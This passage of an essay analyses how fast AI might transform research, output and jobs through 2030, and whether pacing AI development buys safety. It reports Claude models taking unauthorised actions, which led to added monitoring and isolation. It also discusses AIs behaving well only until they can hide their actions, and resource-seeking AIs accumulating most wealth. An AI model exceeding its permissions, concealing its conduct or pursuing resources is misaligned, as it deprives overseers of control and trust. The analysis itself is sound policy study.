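Research needs equipment and physical work as well as thought. About 70% of spending on research and development goes to labour, so MacAskill and Moorhouse try modelling research effort as C^0.7 × P^0.3, where C is thinking and P is physical work and equipment. If P never grows, a 620-fold rise in research effort over the decade requires C to rise by 620^(1/0.7), or about 10,000-fold. C would then have to grow about 2.5-fold each year, which is still well below the newer estimates of AI growth.

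But this formula assumes that enough thinking can always make up for missing equipment. It implies that research effort could grow forever with one microscope and an unlimited supply of AI researchers. If thinking and equipment are poor substitutes, like the tasks in the weak-links model, research effort has a ceiling. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, the same 70/30 split and no new equipment, research effort can never exceed 1/0.3, or about 3.3, times its starting level. Technology would then advance at most about 2.5 times as fast as now, and would slow down again as ideas became harder to find.

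MacAskill and Moorhouse concede something similar in a footnote. They consider a model in which each doubling of research effort adds only a fixed amount to the speed of progress, because the extra researchers increasingly have to wait for experiments that can't run at the same time. A ten-million-fold rise in effort then makes progress only 13 times as fast, and they write that their case "no longer seems clear". Their case fails on this model, because if effort rises steadily, the speed-up climbs from one to 13 over the decade and averages about seven, which gives about 70 years of progress. This estimate doesn't allow for ideas getting harder to find, which would lower it.

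Seventy years of technological progress in ten years would still put enormous strain on governments, while 25 years of progress in the same time might feel like an unusually inventive period. Which is closer to the truth depends on how far AI can reduce the need for experiments and how quickly people and machines can build more equipment.

### Mathematics and medicine

Mathematicians need almost no equipment, and AI advanced very fast in mathematics in 2026. Binder (2026) notes in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that by August, AI systems were producing original proofs on long-standing open problems. Epoch AI found that the share of new mathematics papers acknowledging help from AI rose from 4% in April to 25% in August, and that 6% credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research. Changing disclosure habits could explain part of the rise, but probably not most of a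 sixfold increase in four months.

Drug development is much harder to accelerate. A drug found with AI still faces years of Phase 3 trials, the large late-stage trials that test whether it works and is safe enough to approve. Researchers have to recruit patients, treat them and wait for the results. If a drug takes four years to discover and six to test in people, discovering it instantly would make the whole process only 1.7 times as fast.

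AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system, predicts the shapes of proteins. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that laboratory methods would have needed 80 years to produce what it did in one. But knowing a protein's shape doesn't reveal everything about how the protein behaves, let alone whether a drug that targets it will help patients.

AI could still speed up medicine without shortening any trial. It could find more promising drugs and drop weak ones earlier, and companies could test many drugs at once if they had enough patients and clinics. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that when experiments are scarce and research labour is abundant, it is worth devoting the equivalent of millions of years of research to choosing the best experiments and analysing the results. Simulations could replace some experiments.

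They also point out that overall progress is an average across fields, so a century's worth could arrive even if medicine didn't advance. The arithmetic is right, since if half of all fields moved 20 times as fast and the other half didn't speed up, the average would be 10.5 times. But this reply makes the conclusion much less alarming, because the inventions that made the last century hard to govern were mostly physical, such as nuclear weapons and jet aircraft. A century of progress in pure mathematics would cause problems for few governments, unless it broke the encryption that protects banks and armies.

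Regulation adds to the uncertainty of the forecast. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) reviewed nine objections to very rapid economic growth and found most of them unlikely to be decisive. It concluded that such growth was plausible if AI could broadly replace human labour, but that high confidence was unwarranted, partly because nobody knew how strictly governments would regulate AI or how much physical bottlenecks would limit growth. Evidence from mathematics does little to settle either question.

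### Robots and automated factories

The physical limits would loosen if AI could do physical work too. In what MacAskill and Moorhouse call an industrial explosion, robots and automated factories build more robots and factories, so the number of human workers no longer limits production. In 2025 they thought general-purpose robots were about as dextrous as an extremely drunk person. Binder, a researcher at Coefficient Giving, thinks the obstacle is control rather than hardware. People have handled radioactive material with remote-controlled machines since the late 1940s, and AI that could do every remote job could operate such machines.

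Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, expect this process to start later than the rapid improvement of AI and to run more slowly. A developer can run millions of copies of a new AI system as soon as it finishes training, whereas producing millions of robots takes years. They describe three stages:

- **AI directs human workers.** Workers wear cameras and microphones, and AI tells them what to do. Davidson and Hadshar guess that better workers double output, better-run firms triple it, and people moving from office work to manual work double it again, for a total of about ten times.
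- **Robots replace the workers.** The number of robots in the world most recently took six years to double. Once robots can build robots, the first doublings might take about a year.
- **Very small machines build almost anything.** Small things can reproduce quickly, and fruit flies can double their numbers in days, so machines might eventually do the same.

Davidson and Hadshar call their work a rough research note. The tenfold gain in the first stage looks optimistic, because workers who make ten times as many cars also need ten times as much steel and probably more machines. The third stage is too speculative to plan around.

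Binder has better evidence for the second stage. He used US government tables from 2017 that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, and added the robots and chips needed to replace workers. He then calculated how fast such an economy could grow if it reinvested everything it made, assuming no new technology. It would double roughly every year, or in somewhat under two years after allowing for construction time. If it reinvested only half, it would double every 20 months.

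Today's economy grows far more slowly because extra factories are of little use without workers, so people consume about four fifths of what they produce rather than invest it. Robots would strengthen the incentive to invest because they could do the work. A $30,000 robot that replaces labour costing $30 an hour would pay for itself after 1,000 hours, or about six weeks of round-the-clock work, ignoring electricity, repairs and the cost of running the AI. MacAskill and Moorhouse include running costs and assume a $100,000 robot, which gives a payback time of just under six months.

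The yearly doubling applies to an economy that is already automated. Binder also modelled the transition, starting from today's factories and almost no suitable robots, and found that overall production would take several years to double. In this model, if AI able to do all intellectual work at a competitive cost arrived in 2030, electricity generation would double by about 2034 and again by about 2036. Laboratories would be short of equipment and power for much of the decade in which MacAskill and Moorhouse expect a century of progress. Except in fields like mathematics, most of that progress would probably come near the end of the decade.

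Binder considers a few years of delay a "rounding error", since nobody knows whether such AI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. He also expects regulation to fail in the long run, because any country that allowed the robots would soon be far richer than those that banned them. Both are good replies to someone who thinks an industrial explosion will never happen. But anyone preparing for a disruptive interval needs to know how long it will last, and a few years of permits and construction could double its length.

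Automated factories would help some kinds of research much more than others. Robots could build telescopes, chip factories and test rigs for new batteries, and then run experiments day and night. They could also build hospitals for more drug trials, but they couldn't shorten a trial that follows patients for three years.

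## Whether AI's abilities show up in output and jobs

World output is growing at about 3% a year, not the 19% or so that we would see if the disruptive interval had begun in Christiano's sense. The United States is the natural place to look for an early acceleration, because most of the leading AI companies are there. According to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026), US output grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, up from 2.2% in the second. At 4.3% a year, output takes more than 16 years to double. Even if US growth jumped to 19%, world growth would reach only about 7%, because the United States produces roughly a quarter of the world's output.

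One good quarter is also weak evidence of a trend. In *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, Brown (2026) charts growth of 4% in the second quarter of 2025 and only 0.2% in the fourth. In *Upward Revision in GDP, "Core GDP"*, Chinn (2026) cites an estimate of 2.9% for the current quarter.

Productivity, or output per hour of work, is a better measure of AI's effects than economic growth, because an economy can also grow by adding workers. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) reports that productivity outside farming rose at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter, the fastest since 2020. The first estimate was 3.6%, and the revision of 1.3 percentage points is more than twice the half a point that Cowen expects AI to add to growth. Over the whole year, productivity rose by 2.4%.

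Productivity has grown by an average of 2.3% a year since late 2019, up from 1.5% a year from 2007 to 2019. But this period starts three years before ChatGPT came out, and its growth rate is close to the 2.2% average since 1947. Productivity at corporations outside finance rose by 5.0% over the past year, which could be an early sign of AI's effects, though manufacturing productivity fell slightly. These figures don't separate AI from other causes, and none of them is far outside the normal range.

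### What the investment boom adds

AI already contributes to growth in another way, because building data centres counts as output whether or not the AI inside them makes anyone more productive. Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026) gives the 2026 capital spending plans of four of the largest American technology companies: about $220 billion for Amazon, up to $205 billion for Alphabet, about $170 billion for Microsoft and up to $145 billion for Meta. The total is about $740 billion, compared with about $410 billion in 2025. Not all of it goes on AI, but the increase equals about 1% of American output.

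The boost to American growth is smaller than that because some of the data centres are abroad and many of the chips come from Asia. An imported chip counts as investment when an American company installs it, but statisticians then subtract it as an import, so it adds nothing to American output. The Bureau of Economic Analysis credits investment with much of the third-quarter acceleration and also reports that imports grew faster.

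Investment on this scale shows that the companies expect AI to be a very large industry, but they could expect that without expecting explosive growth. Suppose the equipment lasts five years and investors want a 10% return. A year's spending of $740 billion then has to earn about $195 billion a year, and five years of such spending would have to earn nearly $1 trillion a year, or about 3% of American output. The spending could pay off in an economy growing at its usual rate. Annual spending of $740 billion is also less than 1% of world output, whereas investment in computing could exceed 10% in Epoch AI's GATE model.

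### Jobs

American employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when economists had expected them to add 90,000, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). Yet unemployment fell to 4.0%. Rainey's *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (2026) explains that it fell because the labour force, meaning everyone who has a job or is looking for one, shrank by 178,000 in a month. Over the past year, the labour force shrank by a million.

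Slow job growth is less of a warning sign than it would normally be, because the United States now needs fewer new jobs. In Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026), the economist Dean Baker points out that net immigration is close to zero and says that, by most estimates, the recent average of 47,000 new jobs a month is enough to keep unemployment from rising. AI could still be putting some people out of work without raising the unemployment rate, since those who give up looking for work no longer count as unemployed. But it can't be putting very large numbers of people out of work while unemployment stays at 4%.

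The strongest evidence of an effect concerns young people. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, studied monthly payroll records from ADP, the largest American payroll company. They compared occupations where AI can do much of the work, such as software engineering and customer service, with less exposed ones. Their main estimate controls for changes at each firm, so a company shrinking for other reasons would not distort the result. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the exposed occupations fell by 16% relative to the less exposed ones. Employment of experienced workers held steady.

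The August 2026 revision of *Canaries in the Coal Mine* extends the data to June 2026 and puts the gap at 19%. The gap is measured relative to young people's employment in less exposed work, so it doesn't mean that 19% of young workers in exposed work lost their jobs. If both kinds of work started with 100 young workers and less exposed work grew to 110, a 19% gap would leave 89 in exposed work. Most of the gap comes from employers hiring fewer young people rather than firing more of them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no sign of widespread job losses across the economy.

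Several details suggest that AI is part of the cause. The declines are concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to replace their own work, while employment is flat or rising where AI mostly assists people. The gap also remains after leaving out technology firms or adjusting for higher interest rates and remote work.

Other details weaken the case that AI caused the gap. It shrinks after adjusting for education, so it may partly reflect a general fall in demand for graduates, which would hit many of the same occupations. Some of the divergence began before generative AI, and the pattern is weaker in national surveys than in ADP's records. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore present their findings as early indicators, not proof of what AI caused.

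In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) used the household survey behind the official unemployment rate to check whether unemployment among recent graduates rose in the summer of 2026. They compared recent graduates with older graduates and with young people without a degree. If AI were hurting recent graduates in particular, their unemployment should have risen relative to both groups. They found no significant increase, even when they included people who wanted a job but weren't looking for one.

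Both results could be right. A graduate who can't find a programming job and becomes a waiter reduces employment in programming but isn't unemployed. The household survey also includes far fewer young graduates than ADP's records, so it could miss a modest effect.

The evidence on pay is less consistent. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a study from the asset manager Apollo, compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025. It found slower wage growth in occupations where people use AI heavily but no effect on employment, the reverse of the Stanford result. The employment findings don't necessarily conflict, because an occupation's average can easily hide a fall in hiring among its youngest workers. The wage findings are harder to reconcile. The Stanford payroll study is stronger evidence on employment because it follows individual workers, and it supports a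 real slowdown in hiring young people for exposed jobs. AI is a plausible cause, but nobody has shown how much of the slowdown it explains.

### Why so much ability has so little effect

AI's ability to do paid work has improved far more than any of these statistics have changed. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests AI agents on real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent at the time scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

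The gap exists partly because the latest payroll study stops in June 2026, five months before Fable 5.2 came out. The 41% success rate also overstates how much work a client can hand over, because most projects still fail and the client has to check all of them to find out which ones. Many jobs are harder to hand over than a freelance project, which comes with written instructions and a clear end.

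The larger reason is that people still use AI for very little of the work it could do. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a survey in which 46% of American adults used language models at work by mid-2025, but that can mean asking one question a week. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) cites a Census Bureau survey in which 18% of firms used AI in late 2025. These firms were larger than average and employed 32% of workers.

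Korinek and colleagues estimate that in mid-2026, AI was in significant use on tasks making up 14% of the economy's work, and that people used it about 10% of the times they did those tasks. Multiplying the two gives the share of all work done with AI:

0.14 × 0.10 = 1.4%

They estimate the gain on each piece of work at roughly 35% to 57%. Labour receives about 60% of income, so by their method AI would so far have made the whole economy only 0.3% or 0.4% more efficient. An effect that small, spread over several years, is impossible to see in figures that the government revises by more than a percentage point.

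Even firms that adopt AI may look less productive at first. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call this the productivity J-curve, because measured productivity dips before it climbs. Suppose a firm has 100 workers who each make one unit of output a year. It assigns ten of them to reorganise the firm around AI by cleaning up its data, rewriting its procedures and training staff. Output falls to 90, and measured productivity falls by 10%. The reorganisation is an investment, but statisticians count the hours spent on it and have no way to measure the improvement to the firm. Two years later, all 100 workers are back at their usual jobs and produce 120 units. Measured productivity rises by a third, which overstates the improvement because part of the rise is the return on the earlier work.

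The J-curve can be used to explain away any missing gains as investment, but there is a limit to how much it can hide. If firms moved an extra 1% of all working hours into reorganisation this year, measured productivity growth would be about one percentage point lower. Hiding five points of growth a year would require moving an extra 5% of all hours this year and another 5% the next. That is hard to believe when the firms using AI employed only about a third of workers in late 2025. The J-curve could be hiding a modest effect, but not the start of explosive growth.

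### A model of the years to 2030

Korinek and colleagues modeled how different speeds of AI progress and adoption would affect the American economy by 2030, in work for the Anthropic Institute. One of the colleagues is Charles Jones, of the weak-links model. The group considers three scenarios (modest, substantial and extreme) and doesn't assign probabilities to them.

**How much work AI does.** The model divides people into cognitive workers, who have management, professional, sales or office jobs, and everyone else. About 62% of employed Americans are cognitive workers, and in the model AI affects only their tasks. In the substantial scenario, AI affects 30% of the economy's tasks by 2030 and people use it for those tasks 40% of the time, so AI does or assists with 12% of all work.

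**How much it saves.** AI makes each of these pieces of work about 36% cheaper. Across the economy, this raises efficiency by about 3%.

AI can help a worker do a task faster or automate the task entirely. Suppose reviewing a contract costs $100 in wages and AI cuts the cost to $64. The saving is $36 either way, but if AI automates the review, the worker loses the whole $100 and the $64 goes to whoever owns the AI and the computers it runs on. In the substantial scenario, AI automates three quarters of the work it affects, and the economy creates one new task for people for every four that AI takes over.

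Automation raises the return on capital, so investors supply more capital. By 2030 the economy has 14% more capital than it would without AI. This extra capital accounts for most of the difference between the 3% gain in efficiency and the 8.3% gain in output.

**Displaced workers.** Employers need fewer cognitive workers, and wages fall too slowly to keep them all employed. Each year, cognitive wages close only half the gap to the level at which everyone would have a job. Displaced workers have to search for new jobs, increasingly in other kinds of work, and a software engineer can't quickly become an electrician. Korinek and colleagues assume that switching is about twice as hard as usual in the substantial scenario and four times as hard in the extreme one.

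| At the start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Share of that work fully automated | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New tasks per 100 automated | 50 | 25 | 0 |
| Output, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Growth over the past year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour share | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Cognitive wages, compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
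| Other wages, compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Unemployment among cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment among all workers | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

In the extreme scenario, workers as a group earn almost exactly what they would have earned without AI. The labour share falls from 60% to 45%, but the economy is 32% larger, and 0.45 × 1.32 is about 0.6. Almost all the gains go to the owners of capital. Electricians and nursing assistants do very well because their labour is now scarce, while nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed.

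The official labour share is already down to 52.7%, the lowest since records began in 1947. It covers only businesses outside farming, so it isn't comparable with the 60% in the model. The share also began falling long before AI. The speed of the fall would be more informative than the level, because in the substantial scenario the labour share falls nearly as much in four years as it did in the four decades after 1980.

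Even the extreme scenario doesn't meet Christiano's criterion for a slow takeoff by 2030, which requires world output to double within four years. Growth reaches 15% a year only at the end, so American output in 2030 is just 40% higher than in mid-2026. At 15% a year, output would take about five years to double. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* gives 4.5 years because its model compounds growth continuously. The criterion also concerns world output, not just American output. Mass unemployment among office workers could therefore come years before output doubled quickly enough to meet the criterion. Growth is still accelerating when the model stops, so a four-year doubling could follow.

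### What the model leaves out

If AI becomes as capable as the extreme scenario assumes, the scenario probably underestimates technological progress. Better AI hardly speeds up research in the model. By 2030, AI does nearly half of all cognitive work, but the stock of ideas is only 0.6% larger than it would have been without AI. This is because new discoveries in the model make people more productive but never help to automate anything. Korinek and colleagues call the result a likely lower bound because they leave out this effect of discoveries on automation. They also leave out advances in robotics, which is largely why they stop at 2030.

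Other omissions could make the disruption worse without making growth faster. Brown (2026), in *How AI might reshape the economy*, notes that the model has no recessions, so workers who lose their jobs can't cause further layoffs by spending less. Some economists who reviewed the work doubted that exposed occupations would shrink at all. Others thought the extreme scenario was more of a thought experiment, and others thought the modest one understated what was already visible.

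Korinek and colleagues also surveyed 10,980 American adults in August 2026 and fed the median answers into the model. The result was close to the substantial scenario, with output about 10% higher in 2030 than without AI and unemployment around 5%. Answers varied widely, with about 30% of respondents expecting AI to save no time even on tasks that suit it and 49% expecting it to at least halve the time. Roughly a tenth held views in line with the extreme scenario.

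Today's statistics can't show which scenario is happening, because all three start from the same point in mid-2026 and hardly diverge before the end of 2027. Korinek told Brown that the next year or two would be revealing. In the model, the share of work done with AI rises from 1.4% in mid-2026 to about 1.9% by mid-2027 in the modest scenario, 2.8% in the substantial one and 4.5% in the extreme one. Over the same year, the extreme scenario adds only about one percentage point to the growth of the economy's efficiency, which could easily be mistaken for an ordinary good year. Good surveys of how much work people do with AI would therefore give an earlier warning than output or unemployment.

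### What interest rates reveal

Financial markets offer a different kind of test, because bond prices depend on what investors expect and not on what AI has already done. In *AGI and the EMH* (2023), Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish argued that if investors expected transformative AI soon, real interest rates, which are rates after inflation, would be high. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have little reason to save now and good reason to borrow. People who expect to be dead in ten years have little reason to save either. In both cases borrowers have to offer more to attract savings. A standard formula puts this together:

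real interest rate ≈ impatience + θ × growth in consumption + yearly risk of catastrophe

θ measures how quickly extra spending loses its value to people as they get richer. With impatience at 1%, θ at 1 and ordinary growth of 2%, the real rate is 3%. If consumption grows at 15%, the rate is 16%. With ordinary growth and a 10% chance of extinction each year, it is 13%.

Actual rates have been far lower. In 2025, ten-year inflation-protected US government bonds paid about 2% above inflation. That was up from below zero in 2021, but most of the rise came in 2022, while the Federal Reserve was fighting inflation and before ChatGPT came out. A 2% rate suggests that investors don't confidently expect explosive growth or catastrophe within the decade, though they may see a small chance of either. By the same formula, a one in ten chance of 15% growth would add only about 1.3 percentage points to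 the rate.

Economists disagree about how much interest rates should rise even if investors expect explosive growth. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, output grows at 15% but the return on capital rises only from 6.5% to 8.3%. Investors in their model supply much more capital when returns rise slightly, which limits the rise. Korinek and colleagues assumed a stronger response than past saving behaviour implies, and returns would rise further with a weaker one. But a rise of about two points would be hard to distinguish from the effects of other things that move interest rates, such as government borrowing.

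The formula also assumes that everyone shares in the growth. An office worker who expects something like the extreme scenario faces lower pay and a real chance of losing their job, so they would be wise to save more. If many people thought this way, their extra savings would push interest rates down, counteracting the upward pressure from faster growth.

Investors could also be wrong. A trader who is sure rates will rise can bet against long-term bonds, but the bet may lose money for years before it pays off, and it is worthless if the catastrophe comes first. Low rates are therefore decent evidence that investors as a group didn't expect transformative AI soon, but weak evidence about whether it is coming. A large rise in rates would be more informative if neither inflation nor government borrowing could explain it.

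## Whether a longer disruptive interval is safer, and whether it can be lengthened

People who expect a disruptive interval often hope it will be long, and a longer one is probably safer up to a point. More time would let governments and families adjust, and would give researchers longer to make AI safe. But it would also mean more years with powerful AI before anyone has good defences against its misuse. The slowdowns AI companies have offered so far would lengthen the interval by days or weeks.

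### What extra time buys

With more time, developers can test safety methods on weaker systems and fix what goes wrong before building slightly better ones. Governments also have time to step in if a project looks dangerous. If AI advances in a sudden leap, everyone depends on the judgement of whichever team makes that leap first.

Small steps are safer only if people learn from them. Suppose developers reach superintelligence in 20 steps, each with a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. The total risk is 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18%, which could be worse than a single leap. If the lessons of each step cut the risk of the next by a fifth, the total falls to just under 5%. The lessons also have to carry over to stronger systems. As Yudkowsky argued, an AI may behave well because it can't yet hide its actions, and that reason disappears once it can.

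Society should also get richer during the interval, and AI tools should improve. A richer society can more easily afford expensive precautions, and AI can search for security holes and do safety research. Extra time is therefore most valuable when AI is good enough to do this work but can't yet overpower anyone. An extra year then would be worth much more than one before AI can help.

### What extra time costs

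Bostrom's *Superintelligence* distinguishes step risks, which come with a particular transition, from state risks, which last as long as a dangerous situation does. Building the first superintelligence is a step risk, and preparation can reduce it. The chance that someone uses AI to make a biological weapon is a state risk, so it accumulates every year until defences catch up.

To take invented numbers, suppose that building superintelligence now carries a 20% risk, that each year of preparation cuts this risk by a tenth, and that each year of waiting adds a separate 1% risk. The total risk falls from 20% to just under 16% after eight years and then starts to rise. If each year of waiting adds 2% instead, the best delay is only two years and lowers the total by half a percentage point. Nobody has good estimates of the real numbers, but anyone who wants a longer interval needs a reason to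 think that preparation will reduce the risk faster than waiting adds to it.

Turmoil could slow preparation. Mass unemployment has often led to unrest, and some people partly blame youth unemployment for the Arab Spring. A government facing strikes and riots has less attention for AI safety. A longer interval also gives rivals more time to catch up, which puts pressure on whoever is ahead to drop precautions. According to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, Anthropic abandoned a commitment to pause because its competitors were "blazing ahead".

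People may also get used to each step. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2 because it feared people would use the model to produce deceptive text. It released the full version that November after finding no strong evidence of misuse, and people now use far stronger models every day. Relaxing was reasonable in that case, but the same reasoning will seem just as good before the step that turns out to be dangerous.

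Gradually improving AI has no obvious moment for caution unless someone chooses one in advance. Other feared technologies had one. Physicists calculated whether the first atomic bomb test could ignite the atmosphere before they carried it out, and they checked whether the Large Hadron Collider's collisions could destroy the Earth before it started up.

### Losing influence little by little

A smooth transition could also end badly without any single disaster. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that people could lose control of the world without any AI seizing it. Economies and governments have served people fairly well partly because firms need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. This gives ordinary people some power even where they can't vote.

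Once AI can do people's work more cheaply, a firm that insists on human managers loses business to one that doesn't. A government funded by taxes on AI companies has less reason to please its citizens, much as some oil-rich states can ignore theirs. Culture could also come to depend less on people as AI produces more of what they read and watch and keeps them company. Each step in this loss of human influence could be legal and even popular, and the losses reinforce each other because wealth buys political influence and governments write the rules of the economy.

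A more pessimistic version of the argument draws on Robin Hanson's work on competition between digital minds. It assumes that the first very capable AIs are fairly kind and that people build good defences against rogue ones. But AIs can copy and modify themselves, and some will care more than others about acquiring resources. Those AIs will end up with most of the resources, even if they are rare at first.

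Suppose AIs of this kind own 1% of the world's wealth, and their wealth grows by 30% a year while everyone else's grows by 5%. After ten years they own about 8%. After 22 years they own half, and after 43 years they own 99%. They haven't stolen anything, and everyone else is by then eight times as rich as at the start. But people live on a tiny share of the world's resources, under rules that others can rewrite.

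The best reply is that people would see this coming. If AI systems faithfully serve their owners, they will warn those owners and give them excellent help in preventing it. People don't need jobs to keep power, since pensioners vote and own property without working. In the example, the other 92% could easily tax or restrain the fast-growing group after ten years.

That reply is a strong argument against the claim that disempowerment is inevitable, but it depends on people acting together. No firm or country can safely hold back alone, so everyone might receive a warning and still not change course. They also have to hold back while the people and AIs who want restraint are still dominant, and in the example that opportunity is gone within a few decades. A longer interval helps only if people use it to agree to hold back together.

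Some people who expect humanity to adapt as problems arise distrust plans made this far ahead. Someone who saw an early steam engine in 1712 could not have foreseen railways, let alone written sensible laws for them. This is a good argument against fixing the details now. It gives less reason to expect a good outcome, because AI systems might compete with people for control of governments, which steam engines never did.

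### Covid as a test of visible danger

The case for a longer interval depends on people responding well once they can see a danger. Covid is the best recent test, because the danger was obvious within weeks and almost every government had to respond.

Vaccines were the most successful part of the response to Covid-19. Chinese scientists published the virus's genome on 11 January 2020, and Moderna settled on its vaccine design within two days. Britain authorised the Pfizer vaccine on 2 December, 326 days after the genome was published. The previous fastest vaccine, for mumps, had taken about four years. The American government paid companies to manufacture doses before anyone knew whether they worked, which saved months. Oliver Watson and colleagues at Imperial College London estimated that vaccines prevented between 14 and 20 million deaths in their first year of use.

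Britain's RECOVERY trial was nearly as impressive. It enrolled its first patients in March 2020 and by mid-June had shown that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, cut deaths among patients on ventilators by about a third.

Testing went much worse in the United States. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention sent out faulty test kits in early February, and until 29 February the FDA required other laboratories to get approval before using their own tests. South Korea had approved a company's test 25 days earlier, on 4 February, a week after officials met manufacturers. If infections double every five days, they grow 32-fold in 25 days.

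The best responses to Covid in 2020 came from people who had prepared before the emergency. South Korea was quick because, after an outbreak of another coronavirus, MERS, in 2015, it had changed its laws to allow emergency approval of tests. The vaccines relied on decades of work on mRNA, and scientists had learned from research on MERS how to stabilise the protein that the vaccines use.

Richer countries were slow to share Covid vaccines. At the end of 2021, fewer than one in ten people in the poorest countries had received a dose. Governments also didn't retain the pandemic's lessons well. The World Health Organization's members took until May 2025 to adopt a pandemic agreement, and they postponed the rules on sharing dangerous pathogens and the vaccines made from them. In August 2025 the American health department cancelled nearly $500 million of mRNA vaccine projects.

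So a visible shock can release enormous amounts of money and cut years from a process, provided that experts already know roughly what to do. They know much less about AI, and nobody has a safety method for superintelligence that needs only funding and permission. The incentives are also worse. A country that bought vaccines protected its own people, whereas a country that slows its own AI gives up some of the benefits and may help its rivals. There is also a large industry that makes money by advancing AI, while no large industry made its money by spreading the virus.

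### Warnings and public opinion in 2026

AI itself caused visible shocks in 2026, and the companies were the first to respond. In August OpenAI found that its forthcoming Astra model posed potentially critical cybersecurity risks and paused some of its model work, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). A few days earlier, Anthropic had insisted that its safety measures were good enough to carry on.

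By 1 September Anthropic had also disclosed a partial slowdown, after its Claude models took unauthorised actions. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company paused training in some environments while it added real-time monitoring and strengthened the barriers that isolate its models. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. The response was real and fairly quick, but each company decided for itself how much to do and when to stop.

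The American public would apparently accept slower AI development. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites an October AP-NORC poll in which 64% of adults said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the speed was about right and 8% said it was too slow. In a September Quinnipiac University poll, 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

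These polls are good evidence that a politician could support slowing AI without alarming most voters, but weaker evidence that voters will insist on it, because people can tell a pollster that AI is moving too fast without giving anything up. People also have different reasons for wanting a slowdown, including jobs, inequality and the electricity that data centres use. A rule against using new models for AI research might not help someone worried about a nearby data centre. Members of Congress have proposed bills to regulate the most advanced AI, but none is yet law.

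Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, describes support in Washington and San Francisco for slowing AI as a fragile consensus that changes from week to week. He still expects governments to try slowing it fairly soon, once the speed of progress itself starts to frighten people. If they haven't worked out a good method by then, he thinks they will use a bad one.

### A leader with a margin slows down

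People now use "pacing" to mean deliberately controlling how fast AI advances, as opposed to stopping it. One way to pace AI is for whoever is ahead to use some of that lead for safety. A developer with a secure six-month lead could in principle take six months longer over the most dangerous steps and still be first.

Few companies have such a margin. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in November 2026 that the top American companies are usually within a few months of each other and seldom lead Chinese models by more than 6–12 months. He considers a full stop infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. But he is convinced that developers must "slow down enough to navigate it safely" (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei, 2026).

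A country may have more room to slow down than a company. Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that America's real advantage over China is having about nine times as much computing power for AI, not its few months' lead in research. As AI does more of the research, computing power can increasingly do the work of researchers, so a country with more of it could slow down and later speed up again. One objection is that China might pool its computing power while American companies keep theirs separate. If five companies shared the American total equally, each would have only 1.8 times as much as China. The argument also fails if export controls on chips stop working.

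Amodei hopes that a careful leading company will change how its rivals behave, in what he calls a "Race to the Top". When people take a job at Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. This could plausibly spread safety measures that help with recruitment, but it is less likely to spread a long delay, because a company that delays loses its place in the race. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic's example also encourages others to race towards superintelligence, and that the standard it sets is still far too low.

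### Why six weeks shrinks to two or three days

Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the company wanted time to improve security and alignment, and that no particular incident had prompted the decision. Amodei said he could extend the delay if he wasn't satisfied with progress by January, according to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026).

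The AI Futures Project used its model of AI progress to estimate the announcement's effect. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect.

Starting one training run six weeks late delays the arrival of dangerous AI by only two or three days. The six-week delay applies to pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Anthropic's researchers keep improving their methods in the meantime, and the delayed run can use whatever they discover. annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, calls this an algorithmic overhang. A model that starts training in January should be better than the same model would have been had it started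 in November, so Anthropic recovers most of the lost time.

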